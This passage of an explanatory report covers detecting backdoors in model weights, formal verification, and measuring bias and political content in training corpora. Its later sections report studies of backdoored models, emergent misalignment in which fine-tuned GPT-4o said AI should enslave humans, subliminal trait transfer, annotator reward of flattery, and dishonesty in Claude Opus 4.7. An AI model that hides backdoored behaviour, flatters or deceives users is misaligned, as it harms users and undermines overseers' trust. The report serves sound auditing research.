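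The main measure of success was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and ranking every pair correctly gives an AUC of 1.

A team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) calculated simple statistics for each layer's weights, such as the minimum, mean, spread and largest singular values. It then trained an ordinary classifier on these statistics to separate clean models from those with a backdoor. Another approach in the programme was to select the most informative individual weights and look for a weighted sum of them that separated the two groups. The table gives the AUC for both approaches and the best other result that Reese and colleagues report for the same round.

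| Kind of model | Statistics of the weights | Weighted sum of weights | Best other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware detection, first round | 0.99 | not reported | not reported |
| Malware detection, second round | 0.99 | not reported | not reported |
| Malware detection, third round | 0.72 | not reported | not reported |
| Object detection in images | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning, first round | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
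| Reinforcement learning, second round | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Detectors of this kind also run quickly. ICSI's took less than an hour to check all the models in each round except object detection, which took about 34 hours. But the AUC varies widely even between rounds with similar tasks, from 0.99 to 0.72 for malware. In the object detection round, the weighted sum did hardly better than guessing. Another detector reached 0.93 in that round, so the backdoors were detectable by some means.

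Different files can describe the same network. If someone swaps two units in a hidden layer and moves their connections with them, every output stays the same but the weights are in different places. A classifier that relies on position can then fail. The weighted-sum paper therefore tried sorting the weights in each matrix by size. For small image classifiers that had started from random weights, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 in one set and from 0.44 to 0.90 in another.

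For models fine-tuned from pretrained networks, sorting made the results worse, in one case lowering the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80. The positions still corresponded in these models, and sorting discarded that information. Subtracting a reference model helped, raising the AUC for question answering from 0.90 to 0.97. This fits the results of Zhong and Raghunathan, since a change is easier to find when the starting point is known.

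ICSI could use similar statistics for malware detectors and for question-answering models, so the general recipe carried over between kinds of model, but the detectors trained with it mostly did not. Each figure in the table comes from a detector trained on labelled models from the same round. Reese and colleagues conclude that techniques that work for images often fail for language, and that moving to a new domain took the teams a lot of work. The main evidence that trained detectors can transfer comes from small image networks of three or five layers, where a detector trained on one type of trigger reached an AUC of up to 0.99 on another.

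Backdoors are also harder to detect from the weights of larger models. ICSI's detector became less accurate as models grew, with the dataset and type of trigger held fixed. A larger network can spread a planted behaviour over more weights, so each one needs to change less. ICSI notes that other factors may contribute, since a larger model also yields more statistics and the classifier then needs more training examples. Reese and colleagues say that weight analysis works best on smaller models, and consider detecting backdoors in today's large language models an unsolved problem.

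A team that receives one foundation model is unlikely to have hundreds of labelled models like it. It could make them by fine-tuning copies of a smaller model, as NIST did for its language-model rounds because training from scratch would have cost too much. But copies of one model are more alike than models from different developers, so a detector that can tell defective copies from clean ones may not work on another developer's model. A TrojAI detector also detects only the kind of defect in its training examples. Finding model bias this way would require a large collection of models whose bias was already known.

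Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when defects are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of models with a backdoor and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In a collection like NIST's, where half the models have a backdoor, 90% of its alarms would be correct. If only one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. An alarm gives the analyst a probability but no trigger to test, so someone still has to run the model to confirm the backdoor. Methods that search for the trigger by running the model were arguably the most successful in TrojAI, especially as the models got larger.

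*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted behaviour in classifiers cannot be detected efficiently. For certain learning algorithms, this is true even with full access to the weights and training data.

### Proving limits on the output

Formal verification is an attempt to prove that a network has a precisely stated property. A verifier calculates how the network can behave across a whole range of inputs, instead of running it on one input after another.

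Take a tiny network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1. It has two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

ReLU is a common operation that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers as they are. Suppose an analyst wants to prove that $y$ never exceeds 0. The simplest technique, interval arithmetic, tracks the lowest and highest possible value at each step:

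1. $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so $h_1$ lies between 0 and 1.
2. $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 0 and 2, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 2.
3. $y$ is therefore at least $0 - 2 = -2$ and at most $1 - 0 = 1$.

This gives the interval [−2, 1], which is correct but too wide. For $y$ to equal 1, $h_1$ would have to be 1 while $h_2$ was 0. But $h_1$ is 1 only when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, and then $h_2$ is also 1. Interval arithmetic does not account for this because it treats the two hidden units as if they had separate inputs.

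Splitting the problem into two cases gives the exact answer. Since $x_1 + x_2$ is never negative, $h_2$ always equals $x_1 + x_2$. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $y = (x_1 - x_2) - (x_1 + x_2) = -2x_2$. If $x_1 < x_2$, then $h_1 = 0$ and $y = -(x_1 + x_2)$. Neither expression can exceed 0, and the true range is [−2, 0].

Interval arithmetic is sound, meaning that the output never falls outside the interval it gives. It is also incomplete, because it can fail to prove something true, as it did here. An analyst who gets [−2, 1] knows that $y$ can't reach 1.5, but doesn't know whether it can reach 0.5. The intervals also tend to get wider from layer to layer, since each calculation starts from bounds that may already be too loose. Splitting into cases avoids this, but every ReLU unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 50 such units could require $2^{50}$ cases, about $10^{15}$. Practical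 verifiers combine tighter bounds with selective splitting, and examine only the cases the bounds don't resolve.

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. In 2025 it had eight teams, 16 regular sets of problems and 9 extended sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Scale and speed are still the main concerns, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal as comparing the best methods on both. The organisers run every tool on standard hardware. Each problem consists of a network in one standard file format and a property in another.

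A well-known verification problem uses the neural networks of ACAS Xu, a system for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 hidden units. One property to prove is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit if the other aircraft is far away and much slower. For image classifiers, the usual property is that no change to the pixels smaller than a given amount alters the label. Verifiers can prove this for some networks with millions of weights, but typically only for very small changes to one picture. Language models have billions of weights, and they generate text one token at a time, so each output becomes part of the next input.

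As the previous section explained, there are too many possible prompts to test them all. A verifier can in principle cover a huge set of inputs with one calculation, but an analyst has to define that set and the condition that the output numbers must meet. For a language model, the analyst might try to prove that "no" remains more probable than "yes" after a certain question, even if the numbers representing the question change slightly. The analyst would learn little from this proof about rewordings of the question, because a different word can be represented by very different numbers.

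A verifier cannot yet check whether a network is honest, whatever its size. Honesty depends on how an answer relates to the facts, or to what the model internally represents as true, and nobody has written either relation as a condition on inputs and next-token scores. The answer "The meeting is on Tuesday" may be honest in one conversation and a lie in another, even when the tokens and their probabilities are the same.

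## What can be counted in the training data?

Unlike individual weights, which have no labels, the documents a model learned from are text that people can read, but there are too many to read in full. At 300 tokens a minute, day and night, one person would need about 38,000 years to read the roughly 6 trillion tokens of the Olmo 3 mix. Analysts count instead, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what to count and how to recognise it.

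### From a question to an estimate

To find out whether a corpus leans politically left or right, a team first has to choose something to count, such as the share of documents that take a recognisably left-wing or right-wing position. Then it has to decide whether to examine the data pool or the mix, whether to include languages other than English, and whether to include program code. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied several open models, including OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. They excluded the code and mathematics subsets and non-English documents, so their percentages apply only to the remaining text.

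The team can then draw a sample or scan everything. Ceron and colleagues drew 500,000 documents from Olmo 3's pretraining mix by reservoir sampling, which takes one pass through the files and works without knowing the total number of documents. The program starts with the first $N$ documents as its sample. When it reaches a later document, number $k$, it adds that document with probability $N/k$, replacing a randomly chosen one already in the sample. For any $N$, this gives every document the same chance of being in the final sample. With $N = 1$ and three documents, for example, the second replaces the first with probability 1/2, and the third replaces whichever is left with probability 1/3, so each has a 1/3 chance of being the final sample.

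Scanning a full corpus is practical for simple counts. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) analysed ten corpora totalling more than 35 terabytes on one machine with 224 processors. Their counting tool splits a corpus into pieces, counts in each piece and adds up the results. When there are too many possible values to keep in memory, as with whole documents, it stores a hash, a short code computed from the text. Two different texts can share a hash, which would inflate a count, but the counts of duplicate documents showed no sign of this in a second run with different hashes.

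Elazar and colleagues' search tool uses an index that lists the documents containing each word, like the index of a book. It can find test questions in a web corpus, which an analysis of the code would miss. They searched four corpora for 82 test sets. For 15 of the test sets, at least 5% of the examples appeared in one or more of the corpora.

With or without sampling, the team needs a rule for labelling each document. Searching for keywords takes little computing time. Ceron and colleagues used two language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. This took about 24 hours per 100,000 documents on one graphics processor, so a billion documents would have taken about 27 years.

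Of the 473,837 documents that remained after the language filter, the models classified 18,196 (3.84%) as left-leaning and 10,260 (2.17%) as right-leaning, a ratio of 1.77. If $n$ documents are a random sample and a share $\hat p$ of them has some label, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

or 0.05 percentage points for the left-leaning share. For the ratio, Ceron and colleagues used the bootstrap. They drew 10,000 new samples from their own sample, with replacement, and recalculated the ratio each time. The middle 95% of the results ran from 1.73 to 1.82. These intervals cover only the luck of the draw. They would be just as narrow if the classifier were wrong about half the documents.

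### Sources, languages and duplicates

The easiest counts use information stored with each document, such as its web address. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 85.3% of the three trillion tokens in Ai2's earlier corpus Dolma, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). An analyst learns little from that figure, because Common Crawl contains text from millions of websites.

C4 is a filtered collection of English pages from the April 2019 edition of Common Crawl, and developers have used it to train models such as T5. Elazar and colleagues counted 15.7 million internet domains in it. The New York Times contributes the most pages, but Google's patent site contributes the most tokens. Since a model learns from every token, token counts usually measure a source's share of the training better than page counts do. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) report in *Documenting Large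 Webtext Corpora* that more than a tenth of those patents come from offices that require a language other than English, so much of those offices' text is probably machine translated.

Dodge and colleagues also located the servers for 175,000 randomly chosen C4 pages and found that 51.3% of the pages were hosted in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States and Nigeria had 0.03% as many, though both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. A server's location only roughly indicates the author's, since a Nigerian newspaper that rents a server in Virginia would count as American. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) covers the newer FineWeb and FineWeb-2 corpora, inferring each page's region from its web address and adding labels for cultural topics. Every combination of region and topic had some text, but the amounts differed between regions by a factor of more than 100.

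Duplicates affect all of these counts. Elazar and colleagues, who treated documents with the same hash as duplicates, found 139 million among the 211 million documents in The Pile, a collection of 22 sources. This was largely because its developers had deliberately repeated some sources, such as Wikipedia, up to three times. About half the documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's first LLaMA model, were also duplicates. One templated entry about plant names appeared 213,900 times.

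Comparing hashes misses near-copies, because changing a single character produces a different hash. C4 has no exact duplicates, but when Elazar and colleagues plotted its document lengths, they found suspicious spikes. Some came from a telephone directory site that had generated a page for each number from one template.

Whether to remove duplicates before counting depends on the question. They should be removed to estimate how many people expressed an opinion, but kept to estimate what the model was trained on, provided it trained on all the copies.

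### Which words occur together

Analysts usually measure how often a corpus mentions a group by counting keywords. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) did this for BabyLM, a small corpus meant to resemble the language children encounter, and for the corpus behind the older model BERT. Most patterns were similar, but BERT's corpus had far more terms for Black people and Muslims. Keywords can easily match unrelated text. A search for "straight" finds mentions of roads as well as people, and Dodge and colleagues avoided "Black" in one of their analyses because it has so many other meanings.

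Frequency alone doesn't show what a corpus associates with a group. A common measure of association is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y) = \log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Suppose an analyst cuts a corpus into 1,000,000 windows of ten words each. "Nurse" occurs in 1,000 windows and "she" in 50,000. If the two words were unrelated, "she" would occur in 5% of the "nurse" windows, which is 50. The analyst finds 150, three times as many, so the pointwise mutual information (PMI) is $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. If the windows are independent, a count of 150 has a margin of error of about 24, so the PMI could plausibly be between 1.3 and 1.8 bits.

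If "he" occurs in 100,000 windows and 100 of them contain "nurse", the number expected by chance, the PMI is 0. An analyst could report that "she" is 1.5 times as common as "he" near "nurse", or that the association of "she" with "nurse" is three times as strong. Both are correct, but the second figure adjusts for "he" being twice as common in the corpus. PMI is unreliable for rare words. A misspelling that occurs once, in a window containing "she", gets a PMI of 4.3 bits.

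Analysts can also measure the emotional tone of the text around a group's name by counting positive and negative words. Dodge and colleagues did this for all the C4 paragraphs containing "Jewish" or "Arab", using a word list based on Reddit posts. Of the words counted, 73.2% were positive near "Jewish" and 65.7% near "Arab", a gap of 7.5 percentage points. With a different published list the gap was 2.0 points, and with a short list made by hand it was 1.4. The first list matched over a million words for each group, so chance can't explain the difference between the lists. The gap was in the same direction with all three lists, but its size depended heavily on which one was used.

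The gap varied by source. It was 4.5 points in New York Times articles and practically zero in Al Jazeera articles, where only about 43% of the words were positive for either group. A paragraph about a war contains many negative words whatever its author thinks of the people involved, so this method is better at measuring the contexts in which a group appears than attitudes towards the group. Dodge and colleagues picked this pair from 15 ethnicities partly because a model trained on C4 treated the two very differently, so the result is not typical of the other 104 pairs.

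### When the labels are wrong

The false alarms that backdoor detectors produce when defects are rare also distort counts of rare kinds of document, but here analysts can correct for them. A classifier's sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of relevant documents that it flags. Its specificity, $Sp$, is the share of other documents that it correctly leaves alone. If the true share of relevant documents is $p$, the classifier flags a share

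$$f = Se \cdot p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p)$$

and solving for $p$ gives the corrected estimate:

$$p = \frac{f + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

If a hate-speech classifier with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 3% of documents, the corrected share of documents containing hate speech is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or about 1.1%. Nearly two thirds of the flagged documents are false positives.

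The correction's accuracy depends on how well specificity was measured. If the analysts estimated it by checking 500 harmless documents, of which the classifier flagged 10, the true value could plausibly be between 0.964 and 0.989. The corrected share would then be between zero and about 2.1%, however many documents the classifier had processed. Comparisons between groups can also be wrong because of false positives. If the classifier wrongly flags one group's dialect more often, the comparison will show a difference even where none exists.

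The simplest safeguard is to check a random selection of the flagged items by hand. Elazar and colleagues did this for personal data, examining 100 matches of each type in each corpus. All 100 matches flagged as email addresses in RedPajama were real addresses, but only 7 of the 100 flagged as telephone numbers in LAION-2B-en's image captions were real numbers.

### What a filter removed

C4's developers dropped every page that contained a word from a blocklist. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without this filter and compared the two versions to find out whose text it had removed.

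| Version of the data | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages before cleaning | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All filters except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| Final C4 | 365 million | 156 billion |

The blocklist removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, so the pages it removed were much longer than average. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Other clusters dealt with medicine, law, religion or infant care.

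They then calculated the PMI between mentions of 22 identities and removal by the blocklist. Words for sexual orientations, such as "lesbian" and "gay", had the strongest association with removal. In hand-checked samples of 50 removed pages for each word, 22% of the pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Because the samples were small, the figure for "gay" could be anywhere from about 24% to 50%, but even 24% would mean that the filter discarded a lot of harmless text about gay people.

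The study's best-known result is that the blocklist removed 42% of the documents classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English. The researchers estimated the dialect of each text, without trying to identify its author, using a model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data.

These removal rates are uncertain because they depend on the dialect model's labels. African American English made up 0.07% of the final corpus, about 255,000 documents, which implies about 440,000 before the blocklist. There were about 380 million documents in White-aligned English. If the dialect model mislabelled one in a thousand of these as African American English, that would produce 380,000 false labels, almost as many as the whole group. Web pages also differ from tweets, and a pornographic page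 full of slang could both trigger the blocklist and confuse the dialect model. The blocklist may well have removed African American English at a much higher rate, but confirming the 42% figure would require checking a sample of the labels by hand.

### Political content in open corpora

Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every dataset they examined. The OLMo 2 ratios in this table are calculated from the document counts they report.

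| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, pretraining | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| OLMo 2, second stage of pretraining | 5.2% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
| OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 0.12% | 11.8 |
| OLMo 2, preference tuning | 1.8% | 0.29% | 6.3 |
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Olmo 3, second stage of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
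| Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Olmo 3, preference tuning | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |
| RefinedWeb (for Falcon 2) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile (for Pythia) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |

The classifier's errors probably make the skew look smaller than it is. On news articles that people had labelled, it found 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, mostly because it mistook left-leaning articles for neutral. If its precision and sensitivity were the same on web documents as on these articles, the ratio for Olmo 3's pretraining data would rise from 1.8 to about 2.3. This estimate is rough because precision depends on how common each kind of document is.

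False alarms are harder to allow for. The classifier labelled 14% of the neutral news articles as political. Its false alarm rate must be much lower on Olmo 3's data, where it labelled only 6% of all documents as political, but even a 1% rate would account for about a sixth of those. A second test used documents from the training data itself, but none of them were neutral, so it doesn't measure the false alarm rate there.

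As a further check, Ceron and colleagues counted pages from 94 large US news outlets with known political leanings. In Olmo 3's pretraining data, 84.6% of the matching pages came from left-leaning outlets. This is weaker support than it seems, because 74 of the 94 outlets count as left-leaning, so the figure would have been 79% if every outlet had contributed the same number of pages. Their appendix describes limiting the count to pages that the classifier had marked as left or right, which would mean the check is not fully independent of the classifier.

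A single left-right figure also combines very different subjects. Ceron and colleagues used another language model to count the documents supporting ($S$) and opposing ($O$) each of eight policies, and calculated $(S - O)/(S + O)$, which runs from −1 to 1. In OLMo 2's pretraining sample, 1,513 documents supported more environmental protection and 376 opposed it, a score of 0.60. For law and order, 1,310 were in support and 1,774 opposed, a much more even split, with a score of −0.15. In the fine-tuning data the environmental score was 0.94, but only 313 documents took a position.

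People don't always agree on such labels either. Ceron and colleagues had 200 documents labelled by two annotators and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.89 for environmental protection but 0.48 for restrictive financial policy. Labels with agreement as low as 0.48 are an unreliable basis for training or testing a classifier.

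### Counting in preference data

In preference data, the chosen and rejected answers respond to the same prompt, so differences between them can't come from the subject. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, simple counts show that the chosen answers were slightly longer and more positive in tone, but polite phrases were about equally common in both.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether annotators prefer answers that agree with the user, a preference that could teach models to flatter. It uses up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, paid workers chose the more helpful answer. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of a public website, and Meta's Community Alignment has annotators from five countries. A language model rated each answer on a seven-step scale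 from strong challenge to explicit agreement. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
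| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

An answer should agree with a user who is right, so the overall gap doesn't show that annotators reward flattery. The gap was over 14 points for valid factual claims in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The last column is more informative, because the two datasets differ sharply there despite their similar totals. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the common explanation, that annotators generally prefer agreement, is too simple.

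Some of the detailed results may be noise. The breakdown by validity and content has up to 35 cells per dataset, and the researchers report any cell with more than 100 comparisons. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way. The grader matched the majority of human labels on 275 of 299 examples. It also matched experts' judgements on 92.9% of another 99, but that test covered only whether an answer agreed inappropriately, not where it fell on the seven-step scale.

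Who the annotators are also matters. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites a pool in which 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26, whereas Community Alignment recruited about 15,000 people through a polling company. Most datasets don't let analysts link such facts to the annotators' choices. According to *BA-DPO* (2026), no known public preference dataset both identifies its annotators and contains answers with markers of gender or race, so the paper's experiments on those markers used simulated annotators.

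### Baselines, comparisons and weights

Analysts have to choose a baseline for measuring skew. The ratio of 1.8 for Olmo 3 uses an even split between left and right, though Ceron and colleagues explicitly don't argue that training data should be evenly split. A team could also compare the corpus with the web as a whole or with how people vote. The labels depend on a baseline too, because the classifier's instructions defined left and right by the views of US Democrats and Republicans. An article in favour of public health insurance might therefore count as left-leaning even if it came from a country where conservatives also support such insurance.

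The more comparisons a team makes, the more differences it will find by chance. With 15 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold and no real differences, the chance of at least one false finding is $1 - 0.95^{15}$, or 54%. Ceron and colleagues used the Holm correction, which compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first that fails. When they compared six datasets on law and order, 4 of the 15 pairwise differences were significant after the correction, and another three would have been significant without it. A correction can only account for the comparisons a team reports, so readers also need to know which keywords, word lists and groups the team tried and dropped.

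Finally, the count has to reflect how often the model saw each source. If source $s$ has $n_s$ tokens, the developer repeats it $r_s$ times, and a share $p_s$ of it has the property of interest, the share in training is

$$p = \frac{\sum_s r_s n_s p_s}{\sum_s r_s n_s}$$

Suppose 90% of the documents in a corpus are web pages and 10% are encyclopedia articles, and that 1% of the web pages and 6% of the articles mention a certain group. A plain count finds that 1.5% of the documents mention the group. If the developer uses each encyclopedia article three times in training and each web page once, the share rises to 2.25%.

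Weighting by volume works well within pretraining. Olmo 3's first stage used 90% of the pretraining computation and its second stage 10%, and combining the two in these proportions leaves the left-right ratio at about 1.8. Weighting by volume works badly across pretraining and fine-tuning, because the supervised fine-tuning data, with its ratio of 6.3, takes up 3 gigabytes, against about 4 terabytes for pretraining, and would barely affect a weighted average. Developers use fine-tuning specifically to shape how the model answers, so its influence may be far greater than its size suggests, though we can't tell from the data alone how much greater.

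## Does the training data tell us how the model will behave?

Olmo 3's fine-tuning data contains about six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, so an analyst might expect the model to lean left. To test such an expectation, researchers measure the same property in the data and in the model and compare the results. They can also start from something the model does and look for the documents that caused it. Comparing is easier, but a match doesn't prove that the data caused the behaviour. Some fine-tuning data also has effects that people reading it would not expect.

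### Diseases and demographic groups

*Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) counted how often diseases and demographic groups occur together in training corpora such as The Pile. It compared these counts with the groups that language models associate with each disease, and with how common each disease is in those groups in the United States. The models' associations differed substantially from the actual rates.

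Real-world figures help us tell whether a model learned an association from how often the corpus mentions it or from accurate statistics. Suppose a group accounts for 30% of patients with a disease, but 60% of the passages that mention the disease together with any group. If the model treats this group as the typical patient, its answer matches the corpus but not the world, so the skew is a plausible cause. If the group accounted for 60% of both, the same answer would tell us very little about its cause, because the model could have learned it from the number of mentions or from one accurate table of statistics.

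*Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) compares associations between diseases, race and gender in common training datasets with biases that earlier work had found in GPT-4. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so the comparison assumes that it resembled these datasets. A team that has its model's training data doesn't need to make this assumption.

### When a model seems to exaggerate its data

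Sometimes a model appears to be more biased than its data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, examined this in Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from a written description. Its training data, LAION, is a public collection of images with captions. For each of 62 occupations, they took 500 training images whose captions named the occupation, and generated 500 images from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". If $T$ is the percentage of women in the training images and $G$ the percentage in the generated ones, the amplification is

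$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images but only 10% of those in the generated images. The gap from an even split therefore grew from 25 to 40 points, an amplification of 15 points. The average amplification over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points.

Much of this gap arose because the prompts never stated a gender, while 59.5% of the captions did. Caption writers mentioned gender more often when it was unusual for the job. For mechanics, captions gave the gender for 68% of the training images showing women and 30% of those showing men. Among training images of engineers whose captions gave no gender, 10% showed women, the same share as in the model's images. Words could also differ in meaning, such as "president", which in captions often meant the head of a company or association, while the model mostly drew heads of state.

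Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with captions that were more like the prompts. These are the results for version 1.4 of the model:

| Training captions | Prompts | Average amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | Four standard prompts | 12.57 points |
| Only captions without gender words | Four standard prompts | 8.66 points |
| The captions most similar to each prompt | Four standard prompts | 6.76 points |
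| The most similar captions, without gender words | Four standard prompts | 4.35 points |
| Any caption that names the occupation | The same captions | 0.68 points |

The last figure overstates the match between the training data and the model's output. When a caption stated a gender, the model followed it 98.41% of the time, which is little evidence of what it would do when the caption didn't state one. For captions without gender words, the amplification was 2.05 points.

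An analyst can better predict a model's behaviour by counting the training documents that resemble what users will type. A count of every caption containing "engineer" would have predicted 25% women, but users would have received 10%. Small changes to a prompt also matter. For example, "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

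The study doesn't establish that LAION caused the bias. Stable Diffusion processes prompts with a component from another model, CLIP, whose training data is not public, so some of the bias may come from there. CLIP also classified the gender of the people in the images.

### Political stances

Ceron and colleagues, whose counts of political documents appear in the previous section, also tested whether models' political stances match those in their training data. They used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, for example that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. They gave the models 72 versions of each statement, varying the wording and instructions, and sampled 30 answers to each version. They then used the answers to calculate a score between −1 and 1 for each of eight policy issues, and compared it with the corresponding score for the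 documents.

The measure of agreement was the Pearson correlation $r$, which is 1 when the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Across seven model-dataset pairs, $r$ averaged 0.88. For Olmo 3, it ranged from 0.91 for the base model and its second-stage data to 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning. It was 0.88 for Falcon 2 and 0.66 for Pythia.

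These correlations are high, but each is calculated from only eight points. At that sample size, $r$ has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and Pythia's does not. Ceron and colleagues attribute this to the many invalid answers that Pythia gave. The 95% interval for Falcon 2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98. Five of the seven pairings involve versions of Olmo 3, so they are not independent confirmations. The correlation also does not show whether a model's stances are as strong as those in its data. A model whose scores were all half those of its data would have an $r$ of 1.

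A more serious difficulty is that the pretraining corpora resemble each other. Their stances correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. If a model correlates at 0.88 with its own corpus, and that corpus at 0.96 with a corpus the model never saw, then the model's correlation with the unseen corpus must be at least

$$0.96 \times 0.88 - \sqrt{(1-0.96^2)(1-0.88^2)} \approx 0.71$$

Much of the agreement would therefore have appeared even if the researchers had matched each model with the wrong corpus. Their results fit the view that models absorb the stances common in English web text, but can't show that a particular developer's choice of documents made a difference. Ceron and colleagues say explicitly that they found an association and not a cause.

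The evidence on post-training is also mixed. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compared an earlier OLMo model's political leanings on 32 US Supreme Court cases with its post-training data and found no significant correlation. But only 15 cases had relevant documents in one of the two datasets, and only 10 in the other. With 10 cases, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

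In the doctoral thesis *Analysis and Detection of Social Biases in Deep Neural Language Models*, Dusi argues that bias should not be treated as only a reflection of the data. Training can strengthen an association that is weak in the corpus, and a model's architecture and size may affect which associations it learns. If so, two models trained on the same corpus could differ in their bias.

### Fine-tuning data with unexpected effects

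In all these studies the researchers knew which behaviour to look for in the data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe a case where few people would have known what to look for. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. On a selected set of questions that had nothing to do with code, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original model did not give such answers to these questions.

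In a control experiment, users in the training data asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class, and the model did not develop the broad hostility. A scanner for insecure code would have reported the same flaws in both datasets, so the apparent intention behind the code made the difference. Ye and colleagues describe a related finding in which training a model on outdated bird names led it to behave as though it were living in the 19th century.

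*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes training data that would give readers even fewer clues about a model's behaviour. The researchers gave one model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned on those numbers, then named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before. The trait transferred when the two models started from the same base model, but generally didn't when they started from different ones. An analyst therefore couldn't predict the numbers' effect without knowing which model would be trained on them.

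Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the previous version, Opus 4.7, had training focused on business skills and on resisting adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", and removed it for Opus 4.8. The new model did not show the same misconduct in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a retail business, but it did worse at business because it fell for scams more often and negotiated worse deals.

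Ye and colleagues describe this case as a business-skills dataset that looked like ordinary post-training data. Anthropic refers to "training" and to monitoring "training environments", which may mean reinforcement-learning tasks with rewards rather than a fixed set of texts. If so, there may have been no dishonest document to find, and a reviewer would have had to examine the tasks, the rewards and the model's attempts. Anthropic does not explain in its account how it traced the dishonesty to this training. Opus 4.8 probably also differs from Opus 4.7 in other ways, so outsiders can't check how much effect removing the training had.

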